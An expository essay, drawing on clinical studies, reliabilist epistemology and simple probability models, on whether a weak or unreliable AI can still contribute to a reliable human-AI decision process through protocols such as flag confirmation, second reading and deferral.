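# Can an unreliable AI still be part of a reliable human-AI process?

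## What it means for a component, and for a process, to be reliable

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people make decisions, and often a person has to approve the software's proposal before anyone acts on it. Some of this software makes too many mistakes to be used alone. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether the decisions can still be reliable, and about what rules for using the software this would require.

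For example, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran a commercial program over 25,104 old chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, all of which radiologists had already reported on. The program looked for abnormalities in each image, extracted the findings from the written report, and flagged the X-ray if the image seemed to show something the report left out. It flagged 5,289, about one in five. A radiologist who worked for the vendor reviewed the flagged X-rays in under five hours and dismissed 99.1% of them, most at a glance. The other 47 went to a radiologist at the hospital concerned, who confirmed that 35 showed important findings the original report had missed, mostly lung nodules.

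There were about 150 flags for every confirmed miss. Some of the other flags came from vague wording in a report rather than from the AI misreading an image. Still, a hospital that acted on the flags directly would have recalled thousands of patients unnecessarily. In the procedure that Topff and colleagues tested, a flag had no effect until two doctors, one after the other, had agreed with it.

### The basic terms

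*Stand-alone reliability* is how often an AI's output is right when people use it with no human check. An AI is *unreliable* for a task if its stand-alone reliability falls below the standard the task requires, so the same program may be good enough for sorting an archive but not for diagnosis. An unreliable AI may be weakly informative, with outputs slightly better than chance, or uninformative, like a coin toss. A systematically misleading AI is worse than either, because its outputs are worse than chance on at least some kinds of case.

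A *human-AI process* is the repeatable procedure by which people and an AI produce a decision, and it is judged by its final output. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, the philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) distinguish the process from its individual runs. In medical diagnosis, for example, the patients change from run to run and the doctors may too, but the task, the AI and the rules stay fixed. Because reliability is a property of the process, one lucky diagnosis is not evidence of it.

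The rules make up the *interaction protocol*, which sets who sees what and in which order, who decides, and what happens when there is disagreement. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner et al., 2023), a study of such protocols in medicine, also includes the form of the output (a bare label, a confidence score, an explanation) and the user's expertise. Small changes to the protocol can matter a good deal. If the Dutch radiologists had seen the flags before they wrote their reports, the same program and doctors would have formed a different process, perhaps with a different error rate.

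*Influence* is how far the final output would change if the AI's output were different. It is easy to confuse with formal authority. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, surveyed 70 studies of decision tools in clinical settings and found that in 49 of them a human had the formal power to accept or reject the suggestion. They warn that this person can start accepting suggestions uncritically, in which case the AI's influence is nearly total despite the human's formal power. AI advice can also influence decisions indirectly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some participants reported that the advice had made them second-guess their own plan or assess the patient again. Checking only whether the final treatment matched the advice would miss this influence.

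### Three claims about one process

When people say that a human-AI process works, they may mean that it meets the standard of the task, that it makes fewer errors than the people would alone, or that it makes fewer errors than the AI would alone. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could consult an AI as they wished judged 93.4% of cases correctly, against 94.1% for the AI alone. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. The process therefore made slightly more errors than the AI alone, but this comparison doesn't show whether it made fewer than unaided radiologists would.

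*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical tasks with data on all three error rates. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's advice (simulated in five of the seven) and answered again. In four tasks, the final answers were better than the doctors' first answers but worse than the AI's. For heart traces, for instance, accuracy was 59% for the doctors' first answers, 70% for the AI and 66% for the final answers. Whether a hospital called this process a success would depend on whether it compared the final answers only with its doctors' first answers or only with the AI's.

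In the other three tasks the final answers beat both. The name for this is *complementarity*. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an early experiment with more than 1,500 participants, called it complementary team performance. If L stands for loss, meaning the number of errors or their total cost over a set of cases, a process achieves complementarity when

L(process) < min( L(person), L(AI) )

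The process has to do better than whichever of the two does better alone. The formula contains no term for the standard of the task, and as Ferrario and colleagues point out, a team can satisfy it and still be poor. Take 100 cases and a task that tolerates at most five errors:

| Errors by the person alone | Errors by the AI alone | Errors by the process | Meets the standard? | Complementarity? |
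|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 35 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The top row describes a process that is bad, though less bad than its parts. The process in the middle row is good entirely because of the person.

A real case comes close to the top row. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested software for detecting bleeding in the brain on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The first doctor to read each scan, usually a trainee, made 45 errors (24 missed bleeds and 21 false alarms). One of the AIs made 158. Together the two would have made 42, assuming the doctor dismissed every false flag. The pair therefore achieves complementarity, though the gain is only three bleeds and could be due to chance. But this hospital already has a second radiologist check every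 scan, and only 25 errors remained after that check, so the first doctor and the AI together fell short of the hospital's routine standard.

If the process meets the standard and the AI alone does not, then the process does better than the AI, as long as the same measure of error applies to both. So when the AI is unreliable, only two of the three claims need separate testing: that the process meets the standard, and that it does better than the people would have done without the AI.

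### The trivial case

Ferrario and colleagues use the term self-reliance for cases where the final answer is the person's own. If every case is like this, L(process) equals L(person), whatever the AI produces. For example, a hospital that bought an unreliable program but didn't let its staff see the output would be exactly as reliable as its doctors. In this sense, an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process, as can anything else that has no effect on the answer.

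Ferrario and colleagues make the stronger claim that an unreliable AI can contribute to a reliable process if the protocol limits its influence. The process takes on the AI's errors if nothing limits that influence, while removing it entirely prevents the AI from doing either harm or good. A useful protocol has to let the AI's right outputs change decisions more often than its wrong ones. The question is therefore whether the process makes fewer errors than the same people would make without the AI, given the same time and money.

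The chest X-rays show why this test is harder than it looks. The program's flags added at most 35 confirmed misses to what a radiologist would have found without them, and perhaps fewer. A radiologist who spent those five hours on randomly chosen X-rays might have found some misses too, though probably not many at three seconds an image. Topff and colleagues didn't have anyone review a set of unflagged X-rays, so we can't tell how many.

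### Ways of limiting influence

The Dutch protocol relied on confirming each flag before acting on it. A flag could add a finding to a report but never remove one, and if the program raised no flag, the radiologist's report was left unchanged. Checking flags takes doctors' time. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a study of more than 3,000 cancer patients in which 68 of an AI's 104 alerts for blood clots in the lungs were false, and a radiologist had to check each one. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study of brain scans in which false alarms lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds.

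In another arrangement, the AI serves as a second reader. The person and the AI each judge the case, and any disagreement goes to arbitration by a third reader or through discussion. The AI cannot overrule the person by itself, but its judgment determines whether the case gets a second look. The protocol does not catch an error when both readers agree on the wrong answer.

Under deferral, the AI leaves some cases to a person instead of answering them. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a version in which the AI normally offers a short list of possible answers and abstains when it cannot keep the list short enough. Deferral removes the AI's influence on the cases it hands over but leaves it unchanged on the rest, so it protects the process only to the extent that the AI abstains on cases it would have got wrong. A misleading AI may be confident on exactly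 those cases and therefore not abstain.

A protocol can also withhold the AI's answer until the person has given their own. In the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction, then gave a final answer. The first answer is based on the evidence alone, and the difference between the two answers measures the AI's influence. But the person can still defer to the AI in the final answer, and the delay can reduce accuracy. The doctors in the two studies by Cabitza and colleagues were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first.

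In the strictest arrangement, people treat the AI's output as a lead that independent evidence must confirm. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, studied software in daily use at a Dublin hospital that looks for lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons. A trainee radiologist reviews each flag at once and, if it is unclear, orders a new scan designed to show clots. The new scan can provide evidence that a second reading of the original could not. The software caught 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it analysed. Even so, the share of scans with a reported clot rose from 0.35% in the four months studied before its introduction to 0.63% in the same months a year later. The researchers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the flags and how much from radiologists looking harder.

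### How low reliability can lead to more checking

Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an AI's low reliability can itself "trigger scrutiny, enforce escalation and review". Escalation means passing a case to an additional or more senior reviewer when a stated condition is met. Their suggestion fits two quite different mechanisms.

A written rule can impose review, for example by sending every disagreement to a third reader. This works even if nobody has an opinion about the AI. If the AI makes more mistakes on cases that the person gets right, the two disagree more often, so more cases go to review and the workload rises. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which arbitration rose by 38% when an AI replaced the second radiologist. That increase alone does not show that the AI was poor, since an AI that spots what people miss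 also disagrees with them. *GUIDE* (2026), a proposal for using AI to draft clinical guidelines, recommends review triggered by predefined criteria only for AI that generally performs well. Where the AI is immature, it recommends that people step in proactively.

The other mechanism is distrust, which makes people check more because they think the tool is bad. The same breast screening study found some of this. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from an AI as if it came from a colleague. But the readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a human. Distrust is also a fragile safeguard, because people have to know that the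 tool is weak and keep acting on that knowledge when they are busy.

The opposite tendency, *automation bias*, is to accept a machine's wrong output without adequate checking. In one of the tasks that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 21 specialists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. In 1,494 judgements the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 540 of these, more than a third, the doctor ended with the wrong answer. The process was still more accurate overall, at 80% correct against 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI, largely because in 827 other judgements a doctor who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer.

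Whether a weak AI can make up such losses depends heavily on *error overlap*, the extent to which the person and the AI go wrong on the same cases or rely on the same evidence. The AI in the Stockholm example found 64% of all the brain bleeds. It found three of the 24 bleeds that the first reader overlooked, but would have found about 15 if its misses had been unrelated to that reader's.

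## The philosophical argument for judging the process instead of the AI

When we count the errors that a doctor and a program make together, we assume that the pair is the right thing to judge. Ferrario and colleagues defend this assumption with a 1970s theory of justified belief. The theory was originally about human minds, but philosophers have since extended it to computers.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

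In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. On Goldman's view, called process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

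On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who believes they have seen a mountain goat has more justification after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman sets no minimum success rate for the process and says only that it need not be perfect, so some justified beliefs are false. The believer also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A person who has forgotten the evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it if the evidence was good and memory preserved the belief.

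Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even perfect reasoning from false premises will often lead to false conclusions. Goldman therefore calls a process *conditionally reliable* when enough of its output beliefs are true given that its input beliefs are true. The theory then has two rules:

- A belief from a process that takes no other beliefs as input, such as seeing, is justified if the process is reliable.
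- A belief from a process that does take other beliefs as input, such as inference, is justified if the process is at least conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

The rule for inference makes the history of a belief important. Goldman holds that knowledge requires a sound history as well as a sound final phase. He imagines a person who holds some unjustified beliefs and reasons soundly from the whole set to a new conclusion. The person did as well as anyone could from that starting point, but the conclusion falls short because some of the beliefs behind it were unjustified. One sound history is enough, so a belief with two separate causes can still count as knowledge if one of them is faulty.

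A doctor who thinks carefully about a program's output is doing the last step of a longer process. Much of the dispute about unreliable AI is over whether a good last step can make up for a bad earlier one.

### The extension to computers

Goldman decided, "though with some hesitation", to count only events inside the nervous system as parts of a belief-forming process. On that reading, a diagnostic program is part of the doctor's surroundings and not part of the process that forms the doctor's belief. *Computational reliabilism*, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, counts the computation itself as a process that can be reliable or unreliable. They proposed it because nobody can follow every relevant step inside a large simulation or a modern AI, so nobody can justify its results by checking the steps. In the version that Ferrario and colleagues use, a person is justified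 in accepting the output of a computational process as adequate for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task.

They write "adequate" where Goldman wrote "true" because a field may require more than accuracy. In medicine, for instance, an adequate output also conveys its uncertainty properly and strikes an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms.

Durán (2025) contrasts this approach with transparency, which looks for justification inside the algorithm. Computational reliabilism looks mainly outside it, for what Durán calls reliability indicators. These fall into three families:

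- *Technical performance* covers how accurate the system is, what kinds of error it makes, and how well it copes when conditions change.
- *Fit with the standards of the field* covers whether the system translates the field's concepts properly into something a computer can process, and whether it predicts the right thing instead of a poor substitute.
- *Social and institutional practice* covers how experts and the public scrutinise the system, and how its users monitor and correct it.

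Ferrario and colleagues add that no single indicator can establish reliability everywhere, and that the weight of each depends on the setting.

The indicators also depart from Goldman's theory. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Goldman doesn't require a believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek do. This requirement is an improvement for regulators, who can't approve a process on the ground that it may be reliable without anyone knowing.

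### The argument step by step

In outline, the argument of Ferrario and colleagues runs as follows:

1. A third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting an output as adequate if and only if a reliable process produced it.
2. When a person consults an AI under a fixed protocol, the process that produces the output includes the person, the AI and the protocol.
3. What matters to the third party is therefore the reliability of the whole process, meaning how often its final outputs are adequate over the kinds of case it handles.
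4. The protocol and the setting determine how much influence the AI's output has on the final output.
5. If they limit this influence enough, the AI can often be wrong without the final output often being wrong.
6. An AI that is an unreliable predictor by itself can therefore contribute to a reliable process.

Ferrario and colleagues credit earlier work on trust between people and AI (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) with hinting at the idea of judging the pair, though nobody had developed it as a theory of justification.

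Schmidt and Blatt reach the same view of the process by a different argument. They discuss a rescue robot from the KIARA project whose screen may label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator might conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. The same output can therefore belong to a reliable process for one operator and an unreliable one for another. If so, it makes little sense to call the recognition software reliable or unreliable as a source of beliefs without saying who is using it.

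The argument's weak point is the word "contribute" in its conclusion, because the earlier steps would also hold for an AI that everybody ignores. To fill this gap, Ferrario and colleagues suggest that low reliability leads to scrutiny and escalation. They discuss this in one paragraph, without data or any estimate of how unreliable the AI must be, or how visible its unreliability must be, before people start checking.

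They claim only that such a process is possible, so a single example would prove them right, and the Dutch chest X-ray study comes close. But knowing that it is possible does little to help a hospital choose software. The hospital needs to know how often the extra scrutiny happens and whether it finds enough errors to be worth the time.

Where scrutiny depends on distrust, it matters how people form their opinion of the AI. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, distinguishes how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy its users think it is. On this account, a user's degree of confidence is justified if it comes from a way of assessing the system that tends to make the two match. This is difficult in practice because a system's accuracy can decline as conditions change, and a doctor with a patient waiting can't run thousands of tests to find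 out. Doctors may have to rely on certificates from auditors or regulators. A certificate issued three years ago, when a program was accurate, could then make doctors less suspicious of its current errors than they should be.

Calling a process reliable also requires a threshold for how often it must be right. Schmidt and Blatt criticise computational reliabilism for not setting one. They regard being right more often than wrong as the bare minimum, and argue that the moral stakes should decide how much more to demand, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives. Separate limits matter because a process that rarely raises a false alarm may still miss too many bombs.

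### The dermatologist, the student and the forensic examiner

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate their view with three cases. In one, an experienced dermatologist uses an AI that classifies images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologist looks at both the AI's answer and its uncertainty, reviews disagreements and asks colleagues when the AI's answer conflicts with clinical knowledge. The manufacturer has published many studies of the system, and the clinic audits the AI and its dermatologists, both separately and together. All three families of indicators support the process, and Ferrario and colleagues rate it as highly reliable.

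In another example, a forensic laboratory compares the voice in a short, noisy robbery call with a recording of a suspect. Its software calculates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the recordings would be if one person spoke in both than if two people did. The software is reliable under the conditions for which the laboratory has validated it, and the examiner, Clarice, is reliable too. They usually agree, so combining them improves accuracy only slightly, while every extra round of checking takes up Clarice's time and adds to the court backlog. Ferrario and colleagues propose a way to subtract such burdens from the gain. They conclude that this process can be highly reliable even though the gain is small. Its reliability comes mainly from institutional practices, such as peer review, proficiency tests and rules for when the software must give no answer.

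Only the case of Jack, a mathematics student, involves an unreliable AI. He does exercises with a free language model that makes plausible-looking mistakes, skips assumptions and sometimes invents steps. He asks it for alternative calculations, tries extreme cases and compares the results with textbooks and lecture notes. He often catches the model's mistakes, and its solutions sometimes lead him to correct a mistake of his own. Another student, Lloyd, has forgotten to do the homework and asks Jack for help. Ferrario and colleagues think Jack's record with the model gives Lloyd some reason to accept the answers.

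Even so, they rate the overall reliability of Jack's process as low. The technical indicators are good, but nobody has validated the model for the task and no institution stands behind its use. The dermatologist and Clarice both have good software, so the paper contains no worked example of a highly reliable process with an unreliable AI in it.

But it isn't clear what the low rating means. Ferrario and colleagues define a reliable process as one that usually gives adequate results, but they never say how many of Jack's final answers are wrong. If very few are, the process would be reliable by their definition, and the missing validation would only make it hard for Lloyd to know this. The rating seems to conflate how often a process is right with how much evidence there is that it is right. An unreliable AI limits the evidence more than the success rate, because manufacturers rarely publish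 favourable studies of bad software.

Jack's record is also limited as evidence because he keeps it himself, so it omits mistakes that neither he nor the model noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an extreme version of this problem from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Textbooks partly protect Jack from it. A hospital has the same problem if the doctors who decide the correct diagnosis have already seen the AI's answer. A fair test of the process therefore needs a check that the AI has not influenced, such as a biopsy.

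### Using the AI's output as a premise or as a prompt

Goldman's distinction between reliable and conditionally reliable processes helps show when an AI's errors damage a decision. Suppose a program labels a mole malignant. The doctor takes this as a fact, combines it with the patient's history and concludes that the patient needs surgery. The doctor's reasoning may be flawless, but it starts from a belief that came from an unreliable source, so the conclusion is not justified under Goldman's rule for inference.

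If the label only prompts the doctor to order a biopsy, the doctor infers the diagnosis from the laboratory's result, not from the label. A false label then wastes time and perhaps leaves a small scar, but it doesn't make the diagnosis less reliable. The Dutch radiologists used the program's flags in much the same way, as a reason to look at the image again.

An unreliable AI can also provide evidence if the doctor chooses the premise carefully. The doctor can reason from "the program labelled this mole malignant", which is true and can be read off the screen, instead of "this mole is malignant", which may be false. If three in ten moles with this label turn out to be malignant, against one in a hundred of all moles, a doctor who knows these figures can soundly infer that this mole deserves more concern than most. This inference requires a justified belief about the program's error rate,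 and few doctors are likely to have one if nobody has tested the program on patients like theirs.

Prompts have risks of their own. If doctors look less carefully at images without a flag, they are treating the missing flag as a premise that there is nothing to find. A flag may also influence the second look, because a doctor who has been told where to look for a nodule may be more likely to see one. The Dutch reviewer dismissed nearly all the flags, so the influence of suggestion can't have been strong there, but it may be stronger with a program that is right more often.

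If the doctor and the AI reach the same answer separately, Goldman's point about double causes applies. The doctor's own reading gives the belief a reliable source, and the AI's unreliability does not undermine it. But then the AI has not improved the answer. It may have made the doctor more confident, which would be a mistake if its agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Goldman also discusses Jones, whose parents tell him that his memories from the age of seven are not genuine. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories. Goldman thinks that Jones is not justified, even though the memories are accurate, because he could and should have taken the warning into account. A doctor who accepts a program's output despite knowing that it is often wrong is in a similar position, even when the program happens to be right.

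In the example, a patient who learns that the hospital uses an inaccurate program has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, even if the procedure around the program is excellent. Telling the patient how the hospital checks the program's output could remove the doubt. Ferrario and colleagues provide a 14-item checklist for reporting similar information, including how people consult the AI, what happens when they disagree with it, and how many errors the person, the AI and the two together make.

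### The protocol as written and as practised

A success rate describes a type of process, and a single decision belongs to many types at once. If a trainee skips the second reading late on a Friday, the same diagnosis counts as one made with AI support, one made at a hospital that requires double reading, and one made by a tired person working alone. Each type may have a different error rate. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Goldman noticed it in 1979 and pointed out that a type narrow enough to have only one instance must be either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

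Ferrario and colleagues narrow the choice by holding the task, the AI and the protocol fixed. But "the protocol" could mean the written rules or what people actually do, and the claim that an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process depends on which is meant. A hospital's rules may require two doctors to confirm every flag the AI raises. If the second doctor signs without looking, the AI has much more influence than it would if the rules were followed.

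One family of replies to the generality problem supports judging the protocol as practised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers classify a belief by the psychological processes that actually produced it, and leave out features that made no difference, such as the colour of the believer's socks. If we apply this idea to hospitals, a rule that nobody follows can't make a diagnosis more reliable, because it played no part in producing the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the results of a trial apply to the procedure that the people in the trial carried out, so a hospital that copies only the written protocol can't assume the same error rate.

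Other philosophers would classify processes the way ordinary people do. Most people would probably say that the doctor made the diagnosis "with the help of a computer". That description is too broad here, because it covers both a protocol that tightly limits the AI's influence and one that lets the doctor copy the AI's answer.

Some decisions may not fit any type of process. A diagnosis can rest on a scan, the patient's history, a colleague's remark and an AI's output. *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem* argues that for beliefs with so many sources, no type of process gives the right verdict on whether the belief is justified. That would be a serious problem for a patient who wants to know about one particular diagnosis, but less of a problem for a hospital. In a later defence of reliabilism, Goldman describes Henry, who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of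 her basketball shots. Henry can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to say exactly what it is. A hospital can judge its own reliability in the same way by counting its errors over a year, as long as its staff don't change their technique halfway through.

Processes that involve AI often change over time, because suppliers update the software and doctors get used to it. The philosopher Matthew Frise has asked which period should count when a process becomes more or less reliable over time, as weather forecasting has. A similar question is which cases should count. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2023), Buijsman argues against counting every possible instance of a process. An average over all patients may hide a group for whom the AI is systematically misleading and the doctors do not notice. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask for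 separate error rates for relevant groups of patients, and for new checks after updates.

### Alvarado's objections

Ferrario and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ramón Alvarado for the idea that AI systems extend people's ability to find things out. But Alvarado doubts that computational reliabilism can justify relying on these systems. His *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), the preprint of a chapter published in 2026, sets out three challenges, and Ferrario and colleagues reply briefly to each.

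One challenge, which Alvarado calls "warrant transmission and reliability-crediting properties", is to explain how warrant passes from the indicators to the output, and which properties make the process reliable. Warrant is roughly what a belief needs, besides being true, to count as knowledge. A respected manufacturer and a well-attended training course are good signs, but it isn't obvious how they justify a belief about one patient's mole. Ferrario and colleagues answer that a claim of reliability must rest on many indicators that a checklist can report and that others can inspect and contest. This makes the claim easier to challenge, but it doesn't explain how warrant passes to the output. A hospital could directly test whether some parts of a protocol contribute to reliability, for example by comparing the error rate with and without arbitration.

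Another challenge is "the indispensability of endogenous features in artifactual reliability", the claim that judging a system's reliability requires knowledge of its internal properties. Computational reliabilism was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Ferrario and colleagues reply that it can add to the case for reliability but is often optional. Durán goes further in the slides for a talk, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, and argues that transparency fails as a source of justification because it leads to a regress and to bootstrapping. The regress presumably arises because any account of an AI's inner workings needs a justification too.

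For a human-AI process, this reply seems right about some AI errors and wrong about others. If a biopsy follows every alarm, the laboratory will correct a false alarm whatever caused it. But suppose a skin-cancer program had learned to react to the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. In a clinic where surgeons mark the moles first, its success rate would look good, but it would mostly be repeating the surgeons' opinion. Doctors would take its agreement with them as independent support. Someone who examined what the program responds to could quickly discover that it relies on the ink, whereas its success rate in that clinic might never reveal this.

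Alvarado's remaining challenge concerns "error-related opacity", which Ferrario and colleagues take to be the difficulty of diagnosing failures from the outside. They respond by including monitoring, escalation and control of updates in the evidence for reliability, so that people can anticipate, detect and act on failures. This should help with errors that lead to a disagreement or a bad outcome that someone records, but less with mistakes that the doctor and the AI share. A senior doctor who corrects an escalated case may still not know why the AI got it wrong or when it will do so again.

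The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the related worry that rare but egregious errors can undermine an algorithm's reliability even if it is usually right. Durán responds in a 2025 article by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors. Human checking may help here, because people can often spot an absurd answer at once. They are less likely to catch mistakes that look plausible, like those of Jack's language model.

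### Whether the AI should pass a test of its own

A stricter position is that an AI should meet a standard by itself, before anyone counts the contribution of the people checking it. Reliabilists have some reason to favor this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goldman's 2014 theory of group belief, in which a group's belief is justified only if its members' beliefs are justified and the method of combining them is conditionally reliable. On this theory, a good protocol could not make up for a bad member. Sanford Goldberg similarly argues that if an informant's testimony expresses a belief that falls just short of being justified, a listener who accepts it is not justified either, however sensibly the listener behaved.

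Both comparisons assume that the AI's output goes into the final answer as a belief would. That is true of a doctor who accepts the program's label, and also of a system that averages the two judgements. It isn't true of a program whose flags only send a radiologist back to the image. So the philosophical case for a separate test is strong where people use the output as a premise and weak where they use it as a prompt. (Other philosophers also dispute the details of Goldman's theory of groups.)

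There are also practical reasons to test the AI separately. Schmidt and Blatt attribute reliability to the whole process, but they stress that it depends "to a large degree" on how often the computer is right, for which good measures already exist. The whole process is harder to measure because, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, this requires a record of what the person thought, what the AI produced, how the two interacted and what the truth was. A manufacturer can test its program before selling it, but cannot test the doctors who will use it. If regulators accepted "a doctor will check it" as a remedy for poor accuracy, manufacturers would have less reason to improve their products and doctors would have more errors to catch.

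It is hard to say what test the AI itself should have to pass. If it must meet the same standard as the final decision, no unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process, and the Dutch program would have failed despite the findings it added. A more sensible test would fit the job the protocol gives the AI. For a program that flags possible misses, a hospital would want to know what share of the misses it finds and how many false flags it raises for each one it finds. For a program whose answer the doctor sees before deciding, the hospital would also want to know how convincing the wrong answers are. Ferrario and colleagues could accept such a test without giving up their argument. Their checklist already includes the AI's own error rate but sets no limit on it.

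## What the mathematics says about combining a weak predictor with people

Ferrario and colleagues argue that an unreliable AI can contribute to a reliable process, but they don't calculate how much. We can calculate this with basic probability if we assume how often the people and the AI are wrong and how much their errors overlap. The assumed overlap often matters as much as the AI's accuracy.

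### Multiplying miss rates

Safety engineers often put several imperfect checks in a row, so that one catches what another lets through. This is called redundancy. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies it to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The creators of the test concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a laboratory would use such a model alongside a researcher. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 60%, the share that both miss is

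0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

The AI would miss 40 hazards in 100 by itself, but adding it cuts the number that nobody notices from 20 to 8. If a tired researcher on a night shift notices only half the hazards, adding an AI that notices 70% would cut the misses from 50 in 100 to 15.

The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, so that the AI flags 60% of the hazards the researcher overlooks, just as it flags 60% of the rest. Radpour expects something like this because a language model doesn't get tired or slip into bad habits. But some hazards are hard for anyone to notice, and a model trained on human writing may be poor at identifying dangers that people rarely write about. The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on both conditions.

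The sum leaves out false alarms, which Radpour regards as "operational friction", a minor problem compared with a missed hazard. But without them, the sum can give the same result for a useless AI as for a useful one. An alarm that rings at random in 60% of situations would ring for 60% of the hazards that the researcher overlooked, so the sum would again give 8%. If 50 of every 1,000 situations were hazardous, the alarm would also ring in 570 of the 950 safe ones. Researchers would soon start ignoring it, and the benefit would disappear.

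### A second reader for disputed cases

A better calculation includes both kinds of error. Suppose Anna, a doctor, answers 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, and is right 80% of the time. An AI answers the same questions and gets a share *a* of them right. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise Ben, another doctor who is right 80% of the time, looks at the scan and decides. For now, assume all three err independently.

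With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the cases divide as follows:

| Anna | AI | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 480 | 480 |
| Right | Wrong | 320 | 256 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 96 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 832 |

Ben corrects 96 of Anna's errors and wrongly overrules her 64 times, for a net gain of 32 right answers. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83.2%, and Ben has to read 440 scans. For any AI, the formula is

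accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6*a*) = 0.64 + 0.32*a*

where 0.8*a* is the share of cases that Anna and the AI both get right, and the bracket is the share they dispute.

At *a* = 0.5 the formula gives 80%, which is no better than Anna alone, because the AI is then a coin toss that sends a random half of her cases to Ben, who is no better than she is. If the AI is worse than a coin toss, the process is less accurate than Anna alone. Any AI more accurate than a coin toss improves the result, which supports Ferrario and colleagues' claim that an unreliable AI can contribute.

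But Ben's 440 readings are not free, and the hospital could use them without an AI. Suppose Ben reads a random third of Anna's cases, and a third doctor, Carla, who is as good as the others, settles their disagreements. Ben and Carla disagree with nobody on the remaining two thirds, because Anna's answer simply stands. Ben reads 333 scans and Carla reads 107, which makes 440 again. On the cases with more than one reader, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time, the chance that at least two of three doctors are right. On the rest it is right 80% of the time. The average is

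⅓ × 89.6% + ⅔ × 80% = 83.2%

This is exactly what the process with the AI achieved. In this example, then, the AI adds something to what Anna could do alone but nothing to what the same doctors could do in the same time. The comparison comes out differently for other levels of accuracy:

| AI's accuracy alone | Disputed cases per 1,000 | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy with as many extra readings but no AI |
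|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 560 | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 440 | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 70% | 380 | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| 80% | 320 | 89.6% | 82.3% |

An AI that is right 70% of the time is still clearly worse than any of the doctors, but it makes better use of Ben's time than random double reading does. To do this, it only has to disagree with Anna more often when she is wrong than when she is right.

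In the table, a less reliable AI triggers more scrutiny, as Ferrario and colleagues suggest it can, but that scrutiny is less well targeted. Ben reviews more cases but finds fewer errors per review. Anna is wrong in 37% of the cases that reach him with the 70% AI, 27% with the 60% AI, and 20% with the coin toss, which is the same rate as in a random sample.

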